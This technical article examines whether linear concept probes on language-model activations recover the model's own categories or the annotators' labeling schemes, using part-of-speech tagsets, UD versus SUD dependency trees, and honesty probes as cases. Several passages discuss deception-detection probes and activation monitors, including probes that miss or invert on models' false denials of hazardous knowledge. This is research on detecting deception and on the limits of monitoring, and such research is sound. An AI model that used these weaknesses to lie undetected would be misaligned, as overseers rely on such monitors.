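# Do Concept Probes Recover a Model's Categories or the Labeler's Taxonomy?

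## Concept probes and the labels they are trained on

A concept probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict labels that people have assigned to the network's inputs or outputs. The labels can be grammatical (verb or not), factual (true or false) or ethical (honest or dishonest). Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version to study what a network's intermediate layers contribute. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the general idea to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Google DeepMind now runs probes on user-facing versions of its Gemini model to detect attempted cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

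Researchers train a probe to predict labels that people wrote. Whether accurate predictions show that the model uses the same distinction as those people depends on how researchers use the labels to build the probe.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (46 in Google's Gemma 2 27B). Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, and after the last layer the model predicts the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

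The layers mix in context, so the same word can have different activations in different places. For example, "run" has one activation in "they run" and another in "a run". Most current models process text from left to right, so an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Some older models, such as BERT, also use the tokens after it.

### Building a linear probe

*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the usual probing method, using parts of speech as the example. A researcher takes sentences in which annotators have tagged every word, feeds them to the model, and records the activation of each word at a chosen layer. The researcher then trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the tags from the activations, and tests it on words it has not seen. This training does not change the model.

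The commonest classifier is logistic regression. Let h be an activation with d numbers in it, and let the label y be +1 for verbs and −1 for everything else. The probe consists of d weights, w, and one further number, the bias b. It multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias, then converts the resulting score into a probability:

s = w·h + b

P(verb | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

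A score of 0 gives a probability of one half. The activations that score exactly 0 form a flat boundary through the space of possible activations, with predicted verbs on one side, which is why the probe counts as linear. To find w and b, a computer minimizes the average loss over N training examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses the standard form:

loss = (1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−y·s))

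Suppose one word has a score of 3. If its annotator called it a verb, the word adds about 0.05 to the sum. If the annotator called it something else, the word adds about 3.05, and training shifts the probe's weights to lower the score, even though the model and its activation are the same in both cases.

A simpler probe needs no such fitting. Average the activations of the positive examples to get μ₊, average the negative ones to get μ₋, and subtract:

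θ = μ₊ − μ₋

The probe scores a new activation h as θ·h and classifies it by comparing the score with a threshold. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this difference-of-means probe a mass-mean probe. They prefer it because the weights from logistic regression can point away from the direction along which a model represents truth. This happens when the model represents an unrelated feature along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts its weights away from the unrelated feature, because the tilt separates the training examples better. The difference of means still points along the truth direction, as long as the unrelated feature has the same average in both groups. The tilt is useful for test data from the same source as the training data, so Marks and Tegmark restore it in that case by multiplying θ by the inverse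 of the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together within each group.

The difference of means is simple, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that it depends only on the centers of the two groups, while logistic regression uses every example and can find a better separation when the centers don't show well how to divide the groups.

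Some labels apply to a whole reply rather than a single word. For these, researchers either average the probe's scores over the reply's tokens or read the activation at one fixed position, such as the end of the reply.

### How the labels get in

Both formulas use groups that someone has already made. In logistic regression, y records each example's group, and in the difference of means, the grouping determines which activations are averaged together. Belinkov describes this as one of the method's built-in limits, because an investigator has to choose a property before probing for it.

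The groups depend on an annotation scheme (the labels and the rules for applying them) and on the examples someone chose to annotate. Changing any of these can change the probe without changing the model.

The set of labels limits which distinctions a probe can make. Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates the grammar of many languages under shared guidelines, lists 17 parts of speech in its *Universal POS tags*. It has separate tags for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, so "after" is tagged differently in "after lunch" and "after we ate". Universal Dependencies' *Tagset conversion tables to universal tags and features* notes that the Penn Treebank, an older annotated collection of English, has a single tag for both. A probe trained on Penn tags therefore has no separate outputs for the two uses, even if the activations separate them sharply.

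People settled these inventories by argument, and some of the reasons had little to do with grammar. Universal Dependencies' *Part-of-speech tags in UD v2* reports that the designers considered dropping the proper noun tag, partly because annotators in many languages struggle to tell proper nouns from common nouns. They kept it, partly because many existing tag sets had it and their users did not want to lose it. They also kept a tag for particles, though they described the category as "defined mostly negatively".

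The rules for applying labels can change while the set of labels stays the same. Universal Dependencies' *Executive summary of changes from v1 to v2* records that version 2 extended the auxiliary tag to copulas, the verbs that link a subject to a description. In the project's example of a copula, "Kim is the President", the word "is" was tagged as a verb in version 1 and as an auxiliary in version 2. In "Kim is running", it was tagged as an auxiliary in both versions.

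For a left-to-right model this has an odd consequence. Both sentences begin "Kim is", so the activation of "is" is identical in the two. Under version 1 the probe receives the same vector with two different labels, and no probe of any kind can get both right. Under version 2 the labels agree and the difficulty is gone. The attainable score has gone up because a committee revised its guidelines. (The same revision renamed the tag for coordinating conjunctions from CONJ to CCONJ, which makes no difference to a probe at all. Only the grouping counts.)

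Honesty labels work the same way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used recipe that starts from simple facts about the world. The researcher writes the same sentence as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researcher then trains the probe to predict which instruction was given, using activations from the sentence's opening words, such as "The blue whale is the". The recipe leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the finished sentence is true. The label "dishonest" therefore means that the words came after the deceptive instruction. The model did not choose the words, and nobody checked whether it was deceiving anyone.

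Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens used. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception in other settings, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. A new instruction also changes the model's input and therefore its activations, so this effect is not due to labeling alone.

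The choice of examples can also affect what a probe finds. Marks and Tegmark labeled several sets of simple statements by whether they were factually true. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite direction. A feature that tracked only whether the first number is bigger would produce this pattern, because it goes with truth in the first set and with falsehood in the second. In the 70-billion-parameter version, both sets separated along a common direction. Every label was correct, but a researcher who probed the smaller model using only the "larger than" statements could have found a direction for numerical order and taken it for truth.

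### Accuracy and AUROC

A probe with thousands of weights can score well on its training examples by fitting coincidental patterns in them, so researchers test it on examples they held back. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, train on a random 80% of a dataset, test on the remaining 20%, and then test on whole datasets of other kinds.

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on how common each label is. If nine words in ten are not verbs, a probe that labels every word "not a verb" is 90% accurate. Accuracy also depends on the threshold at which a score counts as a positive label.

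AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two dishonest replies score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The dishonest reply scores higher in three of the four possible dishonest-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

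A probe can have an AUROC above chance and still miss nearly all the lies it is meant to detect, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, not on where the threshold is set. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested a difference-of-means probe on lies that a model told in answer to multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts. The AUROC was 0.62, but the share of lies caught at the default threshold was 0.00. The choice of formula can also make a large difference. On a different set of lies, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.44 for difference of means.

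An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the ranking is backwards. Moustafa and colleagues found that most of their probes scored between 0.12 and 0.16 on replies in which a model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. A probe that scores 0.13 would score 0.87 if someone multiplied its outputs by −1, so the activations do carry information that separates the lies from the honest replies. But nobody would know to reverse the sign without labels from the new set.

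Moustafa and colleagues infer from this reversal that the model represents a plain fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial under safety pressure. The result supports only the weaker claim that a direction fitted to one set of labels correlates negatively with another set, because a probe that had picked up something other than lying could produce the same result.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this happens. It tested probes on questions in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. A probe trained on DolusChat, the collection of truthful and dishonest replies that Moustafa and colleagues also used for training, ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.032, which means it almost always favored the answers that followed the instruction. The two teams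 used different models, so this result does not explain the earlier reversal, but it makes the simpler account plausible.

### Two readings of a successful probe

When a probe does well on held-out examples, one interpretation is that the model has the category, meaning that the distinction organizes the model's processing and would do so even if no labeler had drawn it. A more modest interpretation is that the category is decodable, meaning that someone with labels can read it out of the activations.

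A probe can decode any category that a model has in a form the probe can find, but it may also decode categories the model does not have. Belinkov notes that researchers train the model and the probe separately, and that the probe's score does not show whether the model uses the property in its own predictions. Much early work assumed that the model did use it.

Two probes trained on a model that reads in both directions, one for each version of the auxiliary tag, could both score well even though the two versions group different words under the same name. The model might represent both groupings. It might equally represent finer distinctions between copulas, modal verbs and other auxiliaries, which a probe could combine into either grouping. In either case, it would be premature to call the result "the model's auxiliary category". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a similar limit on their truth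 probes. Because their statements are simple and uncontroversial, they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

Some safety work only needs a probe to reproduce the labeler's distinction. Kramár and colleagues value probes mainly for their low cost. The model computes its activations anyway, and their best probes performed comparably to separate language models acting as monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When a probe's score passes a threshold, the company can intervene. The company decides which requests are disallowed, and the distinction is fine because harmful requests look much like those that defenders make. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also calls the boundary highly nuanced. The model doesn't need its own category of disallowed hacking for the monitor to work, provided that incoming requests resemble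 the labeled ones.

A deception monitor has to do more, because its users hope it will detect kinds of deception that no one thought to label. That hope is reasonable if the probe has found a distinction the model itself relies on, but there is no particular reason to expect the probe to work on those new kinds if it has found only a grouping that fits the training examples.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart in studies of deception, because a new definition usually requires new prompts and replies, so the text changes along with the labels. Linguistics allows a cleaner comparison because rival schemes exist for labeling the same sentences. For example, UD and its variant SUD differ on whether a preposition or its noun heads the phrase. A researcher can record one set of activations and train two probes on it, one for each scheme. A difference in the probes' scores then cannot come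 from the text or the model's response to it.

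## What a probe's accuracy can and cannot show

A probe's high accuracy on held-out examples shows that the labeler's distinction can be decoded from the model's activations, but not how many other sets of labels could be decoded just as accurately. That number can be very large when the activations have many dimensions.

### Eight clusters and 127 ways to split them

Suppose a model's activations have at least seven dimensions and form eight tight, well-separated clusters, one for each of eight kinds of word. Suppose also that no flat six-dimensional space contains all eight cluster centers. A labeler now sorts the eight kinds of word into two groups.

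Each of the eight clusters can go into either group, which gives 2⁸ = 256 assignments. Two of these leave one group empty. The other 254 form pairs that differ only in which group counts as positive, so there are 127 ways to split the clusters into two non-empty groups.

A linear probe can learn any of the 127 splits. In seven dimensions, it has eight adjustable numbers, seven weights and a bias. Requiring a score of +1 at the centers of one group and −1 at the centers of the other gives eight linear equations in eight unknowns, which have a solution because the centers are in general position. More dimensions add unknowns, so a solution still exists. Because the clusters are tight, every activation scores about the same as its cluster's center, so the probe also classifies held-out examples correctly. A labeler could report a nearly perfect probe after separating nouns from verbs or after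 grouping the clusters at random, so high accuracy on one split does not distinguish it from the other 126.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the general count. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of assignments that a linear boundary can reproduce is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For eight points in seven dimensions, this comes to all 256. In three dimensions it comes to 128, which leaves 63 of the 127 splits. Real activations have far more dimensions. Those of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that many probing studies used, have 1,024. If each of the Penn Treebank's 45 tags had its own tight cluster there, in general position, a linear probe could learn any of about 17.6 trillion two-way groupings of the tags.

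Cover also found that a linear boundary can typically fit random labels on up to about two examples per weight. Testing on held-out examples reveals this ordinary overfitting, because a probe that has only memorized its training labels fails on new examples. The test does not reveal the problem in the cluster case, where the held-out examples come from the same clusters as the training examples.

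Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, trained a small network on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to output whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A linear classifier could read all 35 divisions from the network's last hidden layer with accuracy close to 1, although the network had been trained on only two of them.

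The argument assumes that the centers are in general position. If a model represented three independent yes-or-no features, the eight centers might sit at the corners of a cube, and a linear probe could then learn only 51 of the 127 splits. Success on one of those would mean more, because the probe would fail on most of the alternatives. But Bernardi and colleagues show that distorting the cube can make every split learnable while the original features remain easy to read. A researcher who has tried only one split cannot tell which arrangement the model uses.

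### The disputed examples carry the evidence

Rival annotation schemes usually agree on most examples, which makes an overall score even less informative. Suppose schemes A and B use the same two labels and disagree on 5% of examples, and a probe matches scheme A on 97%.

Take 1,000 examples. The schemes disagree on 50 of them, and the probe makes 30 errors by A's labels. Let x be the number of those errors that fall on disputed examples. With only two labels, whatever is wrong by A's labels on a disputed example is right by B's. On the 950 undisputed examples, the probe makes 30 − x errors under either scheme. Its number of correct answers under B is therefore

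950 − (30 − x) + x = 920 + 2x

The probe could follow scheme B on anywhere from 0 to 30 of the 50 disputed examples, so its accuracy on B lies between 92% and 98%. At 92%, it follows scheme A on all 50. At 98%, it follows B on 30 of them and matches B better than A overall, even if it was trained on A's labels. Its 97% accuracy on A is compatible with either result. The undisputed examples add the same number of correct answers under both schemes, so any difference in accuracy comes from the disputed 50.

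Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that probes can differ in this way even when both have a perfect AUROC. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review is positive about the service and 0 if it is negative, and let N be the same for the food. One probe's score is T, and another's is T + 0.5N. The second probe gives reviews that praise the service a score of 1 or 1.5 and the rest 0 or 0.5, so both probes rank the reviews perfectly by service and have an AUROC of 1. But changing the sentence about the food from positive to negative changes only the second probe's score.

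Klein trained many linear probes to detect sentiment about service, using reviews in which food sentiment matched service sentiment 90% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.966, and 37 probes came within 0.01 of it. On reviews where the two sentiments conflicted, those 37 had AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.69. Klein also compared pairs of reviews that differed in what they said about the food. For the nine probes statistically equivalent to the best, changing the food sentiment moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between the scores for good and bad service.

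When Klein balanced the training reviews so that food and service sentiment were unrelated, the shift fell to between 2% and 28% for the near-best probes. The model hadn't changed, so most of the probes' reliance on food sentiment came from the choice of training examples. Some of it may come from the model, whose directions for the two sentiments pointed largely the same way.

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) found a similar ambiguity in methods that look for a concept in a set of several directions instead of one. The set may not be unique, and its properties depend on the method used to estimate it.

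### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well because it has learned the labeling task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve everything about the input. They proposed measuring how much a probe can learn when the labels are unrelated to grammar.

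Their control task for parts of speech assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Run", for example, might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one was much better at memorizing random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

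Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from probes using word identity, which is easier to read from that layer.

That explanation complicates the measure because it means success on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That would have made it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control's design. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but under random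 tagging it always has the same tag, so the control is a simpler kind of task than real tagging.

A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using information other than position.

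### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, using a probe's predictions to compress them. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01 bits. Bob needs the probe as well, so the total is

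description length = bits for the probe + Σ −log₂ P(label | activation)

One way to compute this description length counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and prunes the parts the probe can do without. In the other, Alice sends Bob only labels, not the probe. She sends a small batch uncompressed, both of them train the same probe on it, and Alice uses the probe to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, the later batches take few bits to send.

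Voita and Titov applied both methods to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. At ELMo's layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). This makes sense because the real tags, unlike the random ones, depend partly on context. But under the first method, the real tags took 163 kilobits to encode and the random ones took 267. At layer 1, where context is available, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones took 470.

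Both measures help address the concern that the probe itself learned the task. They are much less useful for choosing between two sensible labeling schemes. If schemes A and B cover the same words and have the same mix of labels, the same random control works for both, so two probes with 97% accuracy also have equal selectivity. A control that gave random labels to whole clusters would expose the eight-cluster problem, because the probe would learn those labels perfectly and its selectivity would be zero. But the researcher would need to know the clusters before building that control.

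Description length can separate schemes that accuracy cannot, because a split that follows large gaps between clusters is easier to learn than one that cuts across them. But if all eight clusters are equally common and equally far apart, no split into two groups of four has an advantage. The measure also favors coarse schemes. Merging two tags adds their probabilities, so sending a label with the same probe never takes more bits after the merge. The Penn Treebank's single tag for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions would save bits over two separate tags whether or not the model distinguishes them.

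A low score from a linear probe is also inconclusive, because the structure may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

### Neighboring words as an alternative explanation

A probe might also predict the labels from information about neighboring words. In "a run", the word "a" is enough to show that "run" is a noun. If the activation of "run" records that the previous word was "a", a probe can learn the right tag even if the model has no category of nouns.

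Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small probes to predict a nearby word from BERT's activation for a given word, using a vocabulary of 8,282 words. At the best layers, the probes correctly predicted the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. At layer 0, before BERT mixes in context, accuracy was between 6% and 12%.

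This led them to the context-only hypothesis, that a grammar probe uses nothing except the identities of neighboring words. Random tags cannot test it, because a word's neighbors don't help predict a random tag. Comparing the model with an untrained network does not settle it either, since training might only produce a better record of the neighbors. Limiting the training data also gave no evidence against the hypothesis. If BERT's middle layers contained ready-made grammatical links, they should have the clearest advantage when the probe has few training examples, but with 512 examples or fewer, probes that judged whether one word was the head of another did better on layer 0 than on layer 6.

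The experiment shows that information about neighboring words is available, but it doesn't show that grammar probes rely on it. That information alone seems unlikely to explain why grammar probes succeed on links between distant words, since the experiment's probes correctly named words three places away only 14.7% of the time. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that this figure understates the available information, because recovering a similar word would often be almost as useful as recovering the exact one.

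In "sat on the old chair", SUD links "sat" to the next word, "on", while UD links it to "chair", four words away. If activations record near neighbors best, a probe could predict SUD's link more easily than UD's, even in a model that uses neither scheme.

### Four tests that go beyond accuracy

Training a probe for each rival scheme on the same activations shows which labels are easier to read out with that kind of probe and that amount of data. It cannot show that the model uses the scheme with the more readable labels, and both schemes might be wrong. One scheme may also be easier for reasons unrelated to the model's training, such as shorter links or more consistent annotation. Repeating the comparison on an untrained network helps identify such cases, because any advantage that also appears there did not come from training. This check is necessary because probes can score well even on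 untrained networks. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones, probes still predicted parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model.

A researcher can also look for structure without training on labels, for example by grouping activations by distance, and then compare the result with each scheme. A match is then hard to attribute to a probe that learned the scheme from its labels. However, the researcher still chooses the layer, the distance measure and the number of groups. If that number is two, a clustering algorithm will return one of the 127 splits of the eight clusters, and it may return another with a different distance measure. The largest differences between activations may also concern something like topic, in which case the researcher would learn little about grammar from them. As Millière notes, this evidence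 is still only correlational.

Disputed examples allow a more direct comparison if the researcher leaves them out of the training data. A probe trained only on examples where A and B agree is not trained to favor either scheme on the rest, so it is informative if it consistently follows one. Klein used conflicting cases to choose among probes trained in the ordinary way. For restaurant reviews on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of changing the food sentiment was 69% of the service gap before this selection and 54% after it, while AUROC fell by 0.012. Conflicting cases can also mislead. If good food always comes with bad service in them, a probe that tracks the reverse of food sentiment will appear to detect good service perfectly.

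Testing a probe on kinds of cases it was not trained on is a harder test. Bernardi and colleagues trained classifiers on some of the eight digits and tested them on the others. Of the 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups that classifiers could read in ordinary tests, only odd-even and large-small carried over to unseen digits better than chance. The network had learned to output these two. In this case, generalization distinguished the network's own categories from the other splits, which ordinary accuracy could not do.

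The result will not always be so clear. If there are eight or more dimensions and the ninth cluster is in general position, then for each of the 127 splits, some boundaries that fit the first eight clusters perfectly put the ninth on one side and some put it on the other. The labels fit both kinds of boundary equally well, so one success could be luck and one failure could be an accident of how the probe was fitted. Consistent success on many new kinds of case is much better evidence.

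Only an intervention can show that the model uses the information. The researcher changes the activations, for example by removing the probe's direction, and checks whether the model's output changes as expected. Information that a probe can read does not always pass this test. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), for instance, probes could often read relations between concepts from Qwen3 14B, but the directions they found had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

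An effect on the output still does not prove that the model's category is the labeler's. Removing the direction that corresponds to T + 0.5N disturbs information about both food and service, and either could be responsible for the change. Klein cites work showing that interventions face a trade-off between removing a concept completely and leaving other concepts intact. Two schemes that disagree on 5% of examples may also yield nearly the same direction, so removing either would have nearly the same effect. To tell the schemes apart, the researcher would have to intervene on the disputed examples and know in advance what each scheme predicts the model will do.

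## The same sentences under two dependency schemes

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained probes for UD and SUD on the same activations from BERT and ELMo, in 13 languages. The probes recovered UD trees more accurately than SUD trees in most of the languages. It is much less clear whether the models, the probe or the shape of the trees caused the difference.

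### Heads and dependents

In a dependency analysis, each link joins a head to a dependent, the word that modifies or completes it. In "the cat", for example, "cat" is the head and "the" is its dependent. One word, the root, has no head, and every other word has exactly one, so the links form a tree. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root, and the tree's height is the depth of its deepest word.

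UD and SUD differ mainly over function words, such as auxiliaries and prepositions. UD links content words directly to each other and makes the function words their dependents. In SUD, an auxiliary is the head of its verb and a preposition is the head of its noun. Kulmizev and colleagues give both analyses of "the dog has chased the cat from the room":

| Word | Head in UD | Depth in UD | Head in SUD | Depth in SUD |
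|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | dog | 2 | dog | 3 |
| dog | chased | 1 | chased | 2 |
| has | chased | 1 | (root) | 0 |
| chased | (root) | 0 | has | 1 |
| the | cat | 2 | cat | 3 |
| cat | chased | 1 | chased | 2 |
| from | room | 2 | chased | 2 |
| the | room | 2 | room | 4 |
| room | chased | 1 | from | 3 |

"Chased" and "room" are one link apart in UD. In SUD they are two links apart, because "chased" links to "from", which links to "room". The UD tree has a height of 2 (from "chased" to "room" to "the"), and the SUD tree has a height of 4 (from "has" to "chased" to "from" to "room" to "the"). The SUD annotation here is slightly simplified. Real SUD also attaches "dog" to "has", but this doesn't change the distance or the heights.

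The two columns of heads differ for four of the nine words. If we ignore the direction of the links, though, seven of the eight join the same pairs of words in both trees. The remaining link connects "chased" to "room" in UD and to "from" in SUD.

UD's designers wanted sentences that mean the same thing to have similar trees in different languages. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, give the Finnish version of the example, "koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta". It has only four words because the ending of "huoneesta" means "from". UD's direct link between "chased" and "room" matches the Finnish link between "jahtasi" and "huoneesta". SUD's designers wanted trees to bring out differences between languages, such as English using a separate word where Finnish uses an ending. The Finnish tree has the same shape under both schemes because the sentence has no function words for them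 to treat differently.

SUD's links also tend to be shorter, which could make them easier to decode if activations mostly encode information about nearby words. *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026) recounts Osborne and Gerdes's 2019 criticism that UD's treatment of function words inflates the distance between linked words.

### The structural probe

An ordinary probe assigns a label to one activation, but a dependency tree describes a whole sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, solved this by representing the tree as distances between words, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. These distances are enough to reconstruct the tree, except for the direction of each link, because linked words are the ones at distance 1.

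The probe is a matrix, B, that turns each activation h into a new vector, Bh. Training adjusts B until the squared distance between two words' new vectors is as close as possible to their distance in the tree:

distance loss = Σ over sentences (1/n²) Σ over word pairs | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here n is the number of words in the sentence and d(i, j) is the distance between words i and j in the annotated tree.

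Squared distances can match distances in a tree because they add up along a path whose steps are at right angles. If B maps just "chased", "from" and "room" onto a plane, then for SUD it could put "chased" at (0, 0), "from" at (1, 0) and "room" at (1, 1). The squared distances are then 1 from "chased" to "from", 1 from "from" to "room" and 2 from "chased" to "room", as in the SUD tree. For UD, B would have to swap the positions of "from" and "room". The three activations are the same in both cases, but if they have hundreds of dimensions, different choices of B may be able to produce both arrangements.

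The researcher reads off a tree by finding the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. On English news text, Hewitt and Manning recovered 82.5% of the links from layer 15 of the larger version of BERT and 77.0% from ELMo's first layer. ELMo's layer 0, which has no information about context, gave 26.8%, so the probe cannot learn to parse from the words alone. But an ELMo layer with random weights gave 59.8%, and linking every word to the next one gave 48.9%, so a good part of the score needs no trained language model.

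Another reason Hewitt and Manning used distances was to avoid "somewhat arbitrary decisions" about whether prepositions and auxiliaries head their phrases. They wanted to let a model's activations differ from the labels on these points while still matching the rest of the tree. Their own labels, Stanford Dependencies, treat prepositions as heads, as SUD does, but auxiliaries as dependents, as UD does.

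Distances cannot show which of two linked words is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix, here called C, to make the squared length of each new vector match the word's depth:

depth loss = Σ over sentences (1/n) Σ over words | depth(i) − ‖Chᵢ‖² |

Kulmizev and colleagues combined the two matrices to get directed trees. Their procedure makes the word with the smallest predicted depth the root, allows links only from shallower words to deeper ones, and picks the tree with the smallest total predicted distance. Because such links can't form loops, this is the same as attaching every other word to the nearest word, by predicted distance, that the probe places higher in the tree.

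They scored the results by unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words with the correct head. UAS depends on the decisions about heads that Hewitt and Manning wanted to avoid. Suppose the SUD probe gets every distance right but predicts that "has" is slightly deeper than "chased". The link between the two words is correct, but "chased" becomes the root and "has" its dependent, so both words have the wrong head.

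### UD's lead and the exceptions

The team used a single multilingual BERT model, which Google had trained on Wikipedia articles in 104 languages, and a separate ELMo model for each language. They took treebanks, which are collections of annotated sentences, from UD, along with versions converted to SUD. For each scheme, they trained probes on every layer and on a weighted average of all the layers.

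UD's average score across the languages rose above SUD's at layer 3 of BERT and layer 2 of ELMo. In BERT, the gap reached 3 UAS points at layer 7 and 4 points when the layers were averaged. With averaged layers, the difference was statistically significant for both models. In BERT's layers 7 and 8, which gave the most accurate trees, UD scored at least 10 points higher than SUD in Italian and Japanese. UD also scored clearly higher in Chinese, Hebrew and Hindi.

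Training one model on many languages at once might have encouraged the cross-language similarity that UD's designers had in mind. This cannot fully explain UD's lead, because each ELMo model covered only one language.

Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish were exceptions to UD's usual advantage. Their results favored SUD, mainly in BERT's first four layers and last two. In layers 7 and 8, SUD's advantage was smaller for Basque and Turkish and almost absent for Finnish. However, the published paper contradicts itself on Turkish and Finnish. One passage gives Turkish a score of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD, which would be one of the larger leads for UD. Another lists Turkish and Finnish among the languages whose results favor SUD, and the conclusion reports no clear preference for either scheme in these two languages. The paper consistently reports an SUD advantage only for Basque,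 so the safest claim about Turkish and Finnish is that UD's usual advantage was weak or missing.

### Controls for data and difficulty

The treebanks range from 3,664 sentences for Turkish to 48,814 for Russian. When Kulmizev and colleagues cut every treebank to the size of the Turkish one, scores fell in some layers for the largest treebanks, but the gap between UD and SUD hardly changed.

They also checked whether SUD trees are harder to predict in general by training full parsers on each scheme, adjusting BERT's weights during training. The parsers scored 89.9 UAS for UD and 89.6 for SUD. When the type of each link also had to be correct, SUD was slightly ahead, 86.8 to 86.5. Neither difference was significant.

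The parser result makes it unlikely that SUD's annotations are noisier or that its trees are too hard for BERT to learn. It is weaker evidence about the original activations, because training changes them. A parser could learn to compute SUD's links during training even if the original activations matched UD's links better. It could also be recovering information that was already there in a form the structural probe cannot extract.

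The errors are more revealing when broken down by word class. In UD, attaching "from" is easy because its head is the noun that follows, "room". In SUD, the probe has to decide whether "from the room" goes with "chased" or with "cat", and a wrong choice counts as an error on "from". As expected, prepositions did better under UD. But UD requires the same decision when attaching "room", so nouns should have done worse under UD, and they did not. UD matched or beat SUD on nearly every class of word, with pronouns as the main exception. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that linking content words directly to each other gives the probe higher accuracy overall.

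### Two explanations for the lead

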